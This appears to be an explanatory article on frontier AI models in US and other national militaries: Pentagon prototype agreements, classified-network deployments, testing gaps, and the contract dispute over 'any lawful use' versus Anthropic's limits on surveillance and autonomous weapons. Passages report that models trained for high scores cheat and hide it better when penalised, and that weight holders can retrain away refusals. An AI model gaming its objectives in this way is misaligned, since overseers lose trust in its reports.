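# Frontier AI in national military systems and the power of a state that leads in it

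## What frontier models, superintelligence and hard power are

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The best known are the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which take in text, images and code and produce text and code. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI build most frontier models, and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba compete with them. Since 2025 the US Department of Defense has signed contracts to use these models in its own systems. US officials also describe superintelligence, which nobody has built yet, as something a nation can lead in.

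States that seek a lead in frontier AI mostly hope to gain hard power, the ability to get their way by force, threat or economic pressure. Examples include a naval blockade and a ban on selling advanced chips to a rival. Political scientists contrast hard power with soft power, which works through attraction or persuasion. A country whose chatbots are widely liked has some soft power, but it does not necessarily have a stronger military.

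### AGI, superintelligence and "Super Intelligence"

Most writers place artificial general intelligence (AGI) somewhere between today's models and superintelligence. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses a common definition: AI that reaches human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay 2025), a sceptical essay on AI and security, found definitions ranging from human-level intelligence, through skill at economically useful thinking, to a new form of life. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". A Chinese plan that mentions it may therefore be less ambitious than an American reader assumes.

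Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, a definition used in *AI Futures Model* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. It would be far more capable than AGI, which could do the work of a competent staff officer or programmer. A superintelligence would outperform the best human strategist, weapons physicist and hacker, each in their own field.

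The US government now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence in general. On 29 September 2026 President Trump, who had complained that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, signed an executive order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that agencies must use the new term in reports, websites and policy documents but need not rewrite old contracts or regulations, and that the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a legal definition. For now, according to a passage of the order quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the term has the meaning that US law already gives to artificial intelligence, which is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations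 or decisions towards goals that people set. That probably includes film recommenders. An American official who says that the country leads in Super Intelligence may therefore be talking about chatbots that are already on sale, whereas the forecasts and the arguments about military dominance concern the technical sense.

### One task or any task

Armed forces used AI long before language models, and most of those systems each did a single task. The best-known American example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. People label thousands of images ("truck", "building", "person"), and a program learns the patterns and draws boxes around likely trucks in new footage. The program can't do anything else, which makes it fairly easy to test, since an engineer can run it on images with known answers and count the mistakes.

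An officer can ask a language model in ordinary English to summarise two hundred intelligence reports, compare supply routes, write software or draft an order, even though nobody trained it for each of those tasks separately. With access to other programs, it can also work as an agent, carrying out a series of steps without a person approving each one. The Pentagon wants such models because of this flexibility, but it also makes them awkward to buy, because neither the buyer nor the seller can list every use in advance and no test covers them all. Buyers must also consider whether a model will refuse a task, which was not a concern with narrower systems such as truck detectors.

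### Training, refusal and where a model runs

Training starts with a network of many billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer's computers feed it enormous quantities of text, and at each point it predicts the next word or fragment of a word. The computers then adjust the weights to make the right answer a little more likely. After months of this on tens of thousands of specialised chips, the result is a very large file of weights. At this stage the model will continue any text in a plausible way, including a recipe for nerve gas.

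Developers then tune the model by having people compare pairs of answers and adjusting its weights so that it gives more of the kind people preferred. This method, which Paul Christiano helped invent, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers also use it to train the model when to refuse, rewarding it for declining to help with a biological weapon and for answering a harmless question about biology. Many developers also add a filter, a separate program that reads requests and answers and blocks some of them.

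These safeguards do not guarantee how a model will behave. Christiano (2026) argues in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that current training yields models that pursue high scores, sometimes by cheating, and that penalising the cheating sometimes makes it cleverer. Safeguards also differ in who can undo them. A filter runs beside the model on a server, and whoever controls the server can switch it off. Trained refusals are part of the weights and are copied with them, but anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model until most of its refusals disappear, for a tiny fraction of what the original training cost.

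That leaves the matter of where the file sits when somebody uses it.

Most customers reach a model through the developer's cloud. The weights stay in a data centre that the developer owns or rents, and customers send their requests there. The developer can usually log requests, apply filters, suspend a customer or replace the model overnight.

On a classified network, which is a government network cleared for secret information and cut off from the public internet, the developer or a cloud contractor installs a copy of the model in a secure data centre. The developer's ordinary staff cannot see what soldiers type, and updates have to cross a security boundary. The government still needs the developer for new versions and repairs, but the developer can monitor the model's daily use only as far as the contract allows and only through a few cleared employees.

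"Edge" deployment puts the model on a device such as a drone, a vehicle or a laptop in a command post, so that it keeps working when an enemy jams the radio. These devices have limited chips and battery power, so they normally run a much smaller model, well below the frontier. Once the company hands over a copy, it can no longer monitor or withdraw it. The same is true of an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the parameters, wherever it runs.

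A developer that promises its models will never do a certain thing can enforce that promise fairly well in its own cloud, less well on a classified network, and hardly at all on a drone. On a drone, it can rely only on the contract and whatever trained refusals remain in the model's weights.

### How the developers came back to military work

Google left Project Maven after its employees protested. In 2018 thousands of them signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and some resigned. That June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and within days it published AI principles in which it pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Other contractors, including Palantir, continued the work on Maven.

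Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "military and warfare" applications by name. That month it deleted the phrase, kept a rule against using its models to develop weapons or harm people, and said it wanted to permit national-security work such as cyber defence. By December it had partnered with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defences against drones. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance, and two of its senior executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI.

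Many of the people who told Washington about an AI race with China stood to gain from it. Transformer traces how technology companies used the idea of the race to argue for lighter regulation and larger defence budgets. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, used a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. These interests don't show that the argument is wrong, and some who make it surely believe it.

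### How near superintelligence is

Forecasts changed sharply in November 2026, mostly because of one document from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR had spent eleven weeks going through Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff to find out how much AI is speeding up AI development. If that effect grows strong enough, each model helps build a better one sooner. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement when it runs without people.

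METR estimated that scores on well-specified tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR attributed most of the change to AI itself and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the staff exaggerate or something other than their labour, such as computing power, limits progress. Outsiders have trouble checking these claims because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). An Anthropic co-founder said that publishing it would risk "handing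 out a road map for others to go faster", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Five days later the AI Futures Project published the boldest of the detailed forecasts, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows down. It defines this roughly as AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world if it could not have both. It also gives a 35 to 65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. Neither meets the group's own definition of superintelligence, though the second comes close.

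Their simpler methods give fairly close dates: 2027 from extending recent progress in a straight line, and mid-2028 from extending staff members' own estimates of how much AI helps them. But the group's record is a reason for caution. Its *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025 treated 2027 as the most likely year for AI to take over coding. By the end of that year its revised model put superintelligence at 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. (Some of that apparent delay may come from comparing a most likely year with a median.) In April 2026 AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its leader Daniel Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. As late as August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called their timelines only slightly shorter in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Even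 the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4% chance to the AI-driven speed-up that they now infer from METR's figures. Forecasters should change their minds on new evidence, but a forecast that moves this far on one heavily redacted report about one company could move back.

On 19 November, Croxton (2026) reported in Defense One, in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as the following year, because AI is speeding up research and could create a runaway loop. That date is the early end of a range. Wang, then Meta's AI chief, wrote the same month that "superintelligence is arriving", and Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* makes clear that he meant the technical sense of the word, not the president's. The blogger thezvi takes the danger very seriously, but in *Quickly, There’s No Time* he puts the chance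 of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thinks that others are treating a possibility as the baseline.

The best evidence against the fast forecasts also comes from inside the companies. OpenAI published richer data than METR was able to and, on a similar measure, found only a small increase in its rate of progress, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam found that the length of task AI can reliably finish in real work at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than forecast in the famous charts. Benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, unlike most research. Neither finding rules out a runaway loop at Anthropic, which has not released comparable data.

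Scientific American reports that some researchers believe nobody yet fundamentally understands intelligence, and that this missing piece will take longer than expected to engineer. Other critics, whose view Mother Jones sets out, take the risks seriously but doubt that AI will improve itself in a runaway loop. They argue that recent gains came with huge increases in spending and computing power, which may not continue, and that models could get better at AI research without setting off an explosion. They think AI could still surpass people in many fields, but less suddenly. Even an optimistic forecast can fall well after 2027. In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that superintelligence could arrive "in a few thousand days", and three thousand days from then would be about 2032.

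Superintelligence within a year or two seems to be a real possibility that nobody has shown to be likely. Governments have not settled the matter either. Transformer reports that fears of imminent AGI shaped the Biden administration's chip controls on China, while Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in the Trump White House, has called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong".

Armed forces are already adopting current frontier models, so it is possible to study how those models enter military use and on whose terms. The value of a national lead in them, especially one that extended to superintelligence, is still a matter of forecasting. Some in Washington expect a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority great enough to dominate every rival. CNAS doubts that even AGI would automatically bring dominance, because the state that had it would still need to convert it into wealth,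 weapons and influence, and could sometimes fail.

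## What AI developers agree to supply to a military

A developer that supplies a frontier model to a military usually also supplies engineers, briefings, joint exercises and advice on what to use AI for. In return, it learns about the military's plans and problems. Most of the public evidence for this comes from four agreements that the Pentagon made in the summer of 2025.

On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Their stated purpose was to develop "agentic AI workflows". Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the agents would take over mundane tasks that people do now. OpenAI's agreement was already a month old, and the official notice of it, in the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), describes a wider purpose, which was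 to develop prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains". "Enterprise" is the Pentagon's word for office work and administration.

The Pentagon may spend at most $200 million under each agreement. It initially committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI, about 1% of that ceiling. HigherGov, a company that republishes federal contract records, lists the same initial sum for Google (*HQ08832590013*), Anthropic (*HQ08832590014*) and AIQ Phase LLC (*HQ08832590015*), which appears to be the firm through which xAI contracted. By the end of March 2026, the Pentagon had extended OpenAI's agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its recorded value by one dollar (HigherGov, *HQ08832590012*). Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* reports a separate $3.5 million contract to train the military's cyber force on OpenAI's platform. That contract had paid OpenAI more than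 the $200 million agreement had. Public records show that the companies had received very little, though spending on classified work may be recorded elsewhere.

### A prototype instead of a purchase

All four are "other transaction" agreements, a legal form that affects how much Congress and the public can see. Ordinary federal contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a long rulebook with standard clauses on costs, audits and intellectual property. Other transaction agreements are exempt from it, so the two sides negotiate from a "blank sheet of paper", in the words of *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. Congress first authorised these agreements in 1989 for research at a single defence agency, and later extended them to the whole Pentagon and to prototypes and production. The aim was to attract companies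 put off by government accounting rules.

The statute, U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, defines a prototype broadly enough to include a "pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes", so a chatbot that millions of people already use can count as one. The Pentagon must also meet one of four conditions, usually that a "nontraditional defense contractor" plays a significant part. That category is broad enough that GAO's list of such contractors includes Microsoft.

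For a prototype expected to cost between $100 million and $500 million, the head of the contracting office must determine in writing that this form of agreement is essential to the project's success. Above $500 million, the Pentagon must also give the defence committees in Congress 30 days' notice. Each of the four AI agreements is below $500 million, although their ceilings total $800 million.

The most valuable part of the statute for the companies lets the Pentagon give them a production agreement without inviting other bids, provided it chose them by competition and the prototype succeeds. Public records list the OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and AIQ awards as competed. A developer with $2 million of prototype work may therefore be able to make a far larger sale without competing again. Microsoft won such an agreement, worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years, to produce augmented-reality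 headsets for soldiers. The headsets had hardware and software faults, and the Army shrank the programme and planned to seek new bids.

GAO found that Pentagon commitments through other transaction agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made them the default way to buy software. GAO's main criticism was that the Pentagon does not track which prototypes led to ordinary production contracts, so nobody knows how well the agreements work. Officials running 10 of the 18 weapon programmes GAO examined planned to switch to ordinary contracts for production, partly because those reveal more about a contractor's costs. The agreements are also missing from USASpending.gov, the main public site for federal spending, according to Poulson.

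### What the released pages contain

The fullest account of the four agreements is The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. It describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that the Pentagon released in 2026 under freedom-of-information law after a news organisation sued for them. The pages consist of the original paperwork with all four companies and later amendments.

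All four agreements have an "information sharing" provision. The Pentagon may give a company data sets for measuring how well a model does military tasks, briefings on "operational missions and threats", and its plans for adopting AI. The company provides its best models, gives feedback on the Pentagon's AI strategy, and tells officials how its models perform and how it expects the technology to develop. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how America's adversaries use AI. Some of the information-sharing meetings are classified.

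The data sets probably matter most to the engineering, because without the military's examples a developer would have to guess what a good answer looks like. For example, a headquarters might want a model to sort thousands of intelligence reports by urgency. If it gives the developer a few hundred reports that analysts have already sorted, the developer can count the model's mistakes, adjust the model and try again. The agreements call this "iterative refinement" and list intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems as areas for it.

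The advice on strategy is more awkward, because a company that sells AI is helping its customer decide how much AI to adopt and for what. Defence firms have always lobbied their buyers, but here the Pentagon has asked for the advice in the agreement itself. It has a reason to, since few people outside the companies know what the next model will be able to do. OpenAI also expects these discussions to widen, and its *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a planned working group of leaders from AI developers, cloud providers and the Pentagon.

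Engineers and policy specialists from all four companies also take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through each decision in an imagined crisis. The companies also agreed to supply "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", meaning predictions of what might go wrong with models they have not yet released.

OpenAI's work then moved closer to operations. An amendment dated 27 February 2026, which took its models onto classified networks, provides for company engineers to work inside the military, helping government staff install and use the system. They can go to "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, which are the headquarters that run American operations in a region such as the Middle East or a field such as cyber warfare. xAI had advertised something similar in 2025. TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts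 to ‘Support US Warfighters’* lists engineers posted with the customer and staff with security clearances among xAI's offers. Such engineers may help a developer see some of the daily use it loses sight of when its model moves to a classified network, though secrecy rules will limit what they can report to their managers.

In the amended agreements, the government redacted the parts that would settle most arguments. It blacked out its descriptions of the new products and services it was buying, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also blacked out all of a section headed "System Oversight" in OpenAI's February amendment. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) found that the same amendment has a heading about testing and refining special "OpenAI Mission Models" with nothing legible beneath it. An earlier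 version of that passage called for "minimal refusal rates", but OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the phrase is in the final agreement. The Google and xAI documents contain no oversight section, but the Pentagon has not yet released those companies' classified-network agreements, which may contain one.

Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that the pages appear to be the first to detail how closely these companies and the Pentagon collaborate. She said the engineers are working "in lockstep" with the military on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The legible text supports her account of close collaboration. It is weaker evidence of what the systems are for, because it lists broad areas of work but not what any particular tool does in an operation.

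### From prototype to daily use

Anthropic had already reached classified work. In November 2024 it joined Palantir and Amazon Web Services to put its Claude models into secure government systems, and in June 2025 it introduced Claude Gov, a version for classified use, according to R&D World. A military can thus get a model through another company's product, without a direct agreement with the model's developer. The July 2025 announcement mentions several such routes, including Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence data, and a text workspace that the Army runs on software from the firm Ask Sage.

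Most Pentagon staff got access to frontier models through GenAI.mil, a website that opened in December 2025 for about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. At first it offered only Google's Gemini. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would join, but ChatGPT was not added until 31 August, together with xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Anthropic's Claude was also supposed to be included, but the company got into a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on use.

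GenAI.mil handles sensitive but unclassified material, so it is used mostly for ordinary office work. The Pentagon's version of ChatGPT, called ChatGPT Mil, offers chat, file uploads and custom assistants for planning, policy, logistics and administration. A person familiar with OpenAI's side of the project gave the example of filling in travel forms.

The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reports that the site passed a million users in two months. It passed 1.3 million in five. The Pentagon claimed that by then its staff had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents" and were "cutting many tasks from months to days". It published no measurements to support the claim about time saved, and a count of users includes anyone who tried the site once.

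On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for AI on its classified networks. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists them as SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some mainly sell cloud computing or chips, which a classified network needs as much as it needs models. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for information up to secret, and the more restricted Level 7. The models are meant to combine data, help commanders understand a situation and support their decisions. In July Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the agreements in her office's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026). Her concerns included what the Pentagon tells Congress and the public about how it uses the tools.

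The long list of suppliers was partly meant to correct the Pentagon's reliance on a single model. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said in September that this reliance had been a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute with Anthropic. Soldiers would have been stuck with that model if it had fallen behind. He said that about 90% of classified work had moved from Anthropic to other developers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Work on Maven had moved months earlier.

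Having several suppliers gives the Pentagon bargaining power but also creates more work. Each model needs its own security approval, and people who have learned how one model responds to instructions must partly relearn this for the next. A team that has built software around Claude can't assume that Grok will behave the same way.

Officials disagree about how good the tools are. Michael said that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok faster than either. He was in charge of replacing Anthropic, so it would have been hard for him to say otherwise. An official who uses GenAI.mil told Vincent that staff must now put work through AI at least once before bringing it into the office, partly to make them learn.

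Another official, who was less impressed, pays for Claude at home and does in 20 minutes what would take four hours on government computers. The official said GenAI.mil offers no way to connect other software to the models, cannot work inside an email inbox and does not let users build agents. The last complaint seems inconsistent with the Pentagon's hundreds of thousands of agents. The official and the Pentagon may be using the word differently, since many commercial products call a saved set of instructions an "agent" even if it takes no action in other programs. Accounts may also have different permissions. In either case, the official is limited by how the model connects to everyday work, and a better model would not fix that.

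### French, British and Chinese routes

In December 2025 the French armed forces ministry concluded a framework agreement with Mistral AI, the Paris company behind the best-known European models, and announced it the following month. The agreement sets general terms so that each service can order models, software or engineering help without negotiating from scratch. It covers all the armed services and some public research bodies, including the atomic energy commission, and the ministry's own AI agency oversees it. The models run on infrastructure under French control. Mistral's models have trailed the best American ones, but buying from a French company means that no foreign government can easily order the supplier to stop serving the French military.

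Britain has both broad understandings with American developers and ordinary purchase contracts. In July 2025 its technology department signed a memorandum with OpenAI that mentioned defence and security as possible uses but bound neither side to spend anything. That September the Ministry of Defence signed a cloud contract with Google worth about £400 million. A smaller purchase gives a clearer example of how a model enters service. The Ministry of Defence's *Agentic AI Solution for ISCM* (2025), a public contract notice, describes a 15-month trial of an AI agent in the Royal Navy's own computer systems, starting in November 2025 with a defined group of users. The ministry wanted a modular system that it could later connect to other defence networks. The trial is limited in scale, like an American prototype agreement, but the ministry arranged it under Britain's ordinary procurement law.

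China's armed forces may not need an agreement with a model's developer. DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of many of their models under licences that allow almost any use. A military institute can download one, install it on its own computers and hire a contractor to adapt it. It can do the same with foreign open-weight models. In 2024 researchers with ties to China's Academy of Military Science described a military chatbot they had built on Meta's Llama, although Meta's terms forbade military use.

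The public evidence on Chinese procurement is thin, and consists mostly of tender notices, patents and research papers. In October 2025 Reuters reported seeing a dozen tenders from that year in which parts of the People's Liberation Army asked for DeepSeek models, and one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen. A few months earlier a senior American official had told Reuters that DeepSeek's name appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the army and its suppliers, and that the company was helping willingly. Reuters could not verify this. The official's count covers far more organisations, so the two counts need not conflict. A tender only shows what a unit wanted to buy, and outsiders rarely learn whether the system arrived or worked. The army does not publish its most sensitive purchases. No outsider has released Chinese contract papers comparable to the 400 pages from Washington,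 so nobody can say whether Chinese developers also brief commanders or send engineers to headquarters.

### Testing and the case for speed

Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. In August 2025 remarks republished by the institute, she argued that the Pentagon's four agreements that year allowed much less time for testing and risk assessment than military systems normally get. Judging by public results, she thought the models would probably fail the standards for systems that support critical military work. She granted that some experiments and research projects can do without such checks. The Pentagon called the agreements prototypes but also promised that they would address critical national security problems, so it is unclear whether they qualify for that exception. Her objection has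 applied more strongly since May 2026, when the Pentagon put models from several of the same companies on classified networks "for lawful operational use", because that is hard to describe as an experiment.

Khlaaf's example was Grok. In July 2025 xAI changed the standing instructions that its chatbot receives before each conversation, and Grok began to praise Adolf Hitler. The Pentagon announced xAI's award days later. Khlaaf was concerned that a few lines of text from the company had changed how the model answered everyone. A hostile state that gained access to those lines could do the same more carefully. On a classified network, the government can inspect an update before installing it, which reduces the danger if the inspectors are competent.

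The Pentagon's independent test office, which is best placed to give an independent opinion on a language model, has lost most of its civilian staff. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, which reports GAO's findings. He forecast savings of $300 million a year in his memo. By February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 projects on a fast track for prototypes and early fielding, and its own staff warned that the services could use fast routes to avoid tests that the law requires. GAO was looking at weapons programmes, and its findings do not show that anyone skipped a required test of a language model.

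That background makes the risk forecasts in the four agreements look more important. The Pentagon wants them in order to avoid "strategic surprise", and the agreements credit AI developers with "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft". Khlaaf told The Intercept that the forecasts so far have contained little evidence and have emphasised risks that suit the companies, such as an arms race. She sees a conflict of interest in letting a company report on the dangers of its own product. That is a fair objection to treating a company's forecasts as final, but they seem worth having as one source among several, because the developer sees a new model months before anyone else and may be the only one who knows that it behaves strangely.

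The Pentagon argues that it should adopt AI quickly because the technology and US rivals are moving fast. "Every month this industry changes", Michael said, and an unnamed official told Vincent that the department was working at "wartime speed" to deploy new tools before adversaries adapted to them. CDAO presented the 2025 awards as proof that military buying can keep up with the technology. The argument has some merit, because by the end of a two-year evaluation the developer would have long since replaced the model. Soldiers would meanwhile have gone without it or, like the official with the Claude subscription, used a better one at home.

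But rapid change is a better reason for shorter, more frequent tests than for fewer testers. Each new version of a model is partly a new product, so a test result from March may not hold for the version that arrives in June. The Pentagon also has products from eight companies on its classified networks, which multiplies the number of versions to check.

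## Who sets the limits on use

Until 2026 a developer could sell a model to the Pentagon and keep its own rules on how the military used it. Hegseth moved to end that on 9 January 2026 in a strategy memorandum to senior leaders at the Department of War (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the military must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

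That language is an all-lawful-purposes clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits. A developer that accepts it gives up its own list of banned uses, or at least the power to hold the Pentagon to that list. The limits on use then depend largely on who interprets the law. For classified work that is usually the Pentagon's own lawyers, and courts have few chances to disagree with them.

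By the end of February, Anthropic had refused the clause and OpenAI had accepted it. After Anthropic's refusal, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026), Altman announced late on 27 February that the Pentagon had agreed to safety limits much like Anthropic's, which officials had spent days calling "woke". The contract wording suggests that OpenAI's limits were not the same as Anthropic's.

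### The wording OpenAI published

OpenAI published part of the agreement the next day, together with three "red lines" barring the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons systems, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit". All three read as unconditional bans, but the contract language is more conditional.

The published passage lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", with some conditions. Use must respect applicable law, which "lawful" already requires, and operational requirements, which the Pentagon decides for itself. It must also follow established protocols for safety and oversight. Those might constrain the Pentagon, but the passage doesn't name any.

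The system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". The limit does not apply to a weapon if no rule requires human control of it. The word "independently" narrows the limit further, since a model that proposes targets to a hurried officer is arguably not directing the weapon on its own.

Similarly, the system may not take over a high-stakes decision that needs a person's approval "under the same authorities", so the limit applies only if an existing rule already reserves that decision for a person. The passage does not separately ban social credit.

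Another sentence cites Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, and gives its date, 25 January 2023. It requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before anyone deploys AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems. A weapon that passes the tests is acceptable under this requirement.

In intelligence work, the handling of private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment (which forbids unreasonable searches), two intelligence statutes, and Executive Order 12333 (a presidential order on intelligence gathering). The system may not carry out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", which seems to permit monitoring under even a loose constraint. The system may not be used for domestic law enforcement except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the army's role in policing, and other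 laws allow it.

### A ban and a promise to obey the law

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), said the company wanted to bar the Pentagon from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no person involved. He supports lawful foreign intelligence and partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine. He thinks even fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to defence, but he considers today's frontier models too unreliable to run them. He says Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability and the Pentagon did not accept. The company said the Pentagon's last proposed wording "made virtually no progress" on either restriction, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026).

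A supplier's ban on a specific activity applies even when that activity is legal, whereas a government's promise to follow existing law rules out only what is already illegal. The promise gives the supplier an extra remedy if the government breaks the law, but no remedy for lawful uses.

Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, thinks critics make too much of this. The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* reports her argument that anyone who distrusts the government's reading of laws and contracts can't also believe that Anthropic's contractual limits would have held. That is a good reply to anyone who expects the Pentagon to cheat, but it doesn't apply to at least two uses that Anthropic wanted to prevent and that the Pentagon could pursue honestly and within the law.

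### Bought data about citizens

American agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Amodei says the law has not yet closed this gap, and notes that the intelligence agencies have acknowledged the privacy concerns.

The most detailed critique of OpenAI's contract is *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on the popular blog Astral Codex Ten by anonymous writers who consulted a national security lawyer. They see one main exception, which a 2018 Supreme Court ruling created for some phone location data. Even that exception is doubtful, because the case concerned records that police had demanded from a phone company, and in 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not think the ruling covered data it bought.

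Cost used to limit what an agency could do with such data. It could search a million messages for a dissident's name, but the dissident could evade the search by no longer using the name. A language model can read all the messages, infer from context whom they are about, and combine them with location records. Astral Codex Ten gives the hypothetical example of an agency using one to assign every citizen a "presumed loyalty" score.

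Anthropic's exception would rule this out whether or not it is legal. OpenAI's wording of 27 February apparently would not, because no statute forbids the analysis. OpenAI then went back to the Pentagon and on 2 March published an addition, under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The Pentagon understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking, including with commercially acquired personal data. The addition is an improvement because it explicitly forbids something the law allows.

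The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave some room for surveillance of Americans. According to Astral Codex Ten, intelligence agencies are barred from seeking Americans' communications in bulk, but they may keep what they pick up "incidentally" while pursuing foreigners and later search it for a particular person. By similar reasoning, a search for foreign agents in a purchased database could cover every American in it. OpenAI also reports that the Pentagon "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the system. Those agencies are the most likely to want such analysis, so the assurance matters a good deal, but it is not in the new contract language that OpenAI quoted.

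A change in the law could tighten or loosen the limit. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate never took it up. Had it become law, even a clause that simply allowed all lawful purposes would have excluded those purchases. After the attacks of September 2001, government lawyers concluded that President George W. Bush could authorise bulk collection of phone and internet records without warrants. Under a contract that allows any lawful use, an opinion like that widens what the model may do, and the supplier may never learn of it. A contractual ban on the activity itself would still apply. OpenAI's addition falls between these two kinds of terms, because it names the activity but opens with "Consistent with applicable laws".

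### A weapon that Pentagon policy allows

Current Pentagon policy does not require a person to approve each attack by an autonomous weapon, as The Decoder points out. The policy would allow, for example, a drone that circles over a set area for two hours, looks for one type of air-defence radar, and attacks any it finds without asking anyone. The drone would have to pass the required reviews and let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Astral Codex Ten, there appears to be no statute specifically on autonomous weapons, although the general laws on armed force still apply.

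Anthropic's exception would probably exclude Claude from this drone, because the drone selects and attacks the radar on its own. A Pentagon lawyer might answer that a person chose the area and the type of target. OpenAI's contract language would not exclude ChatGPT, since no policy requires human control at the moment of attack.

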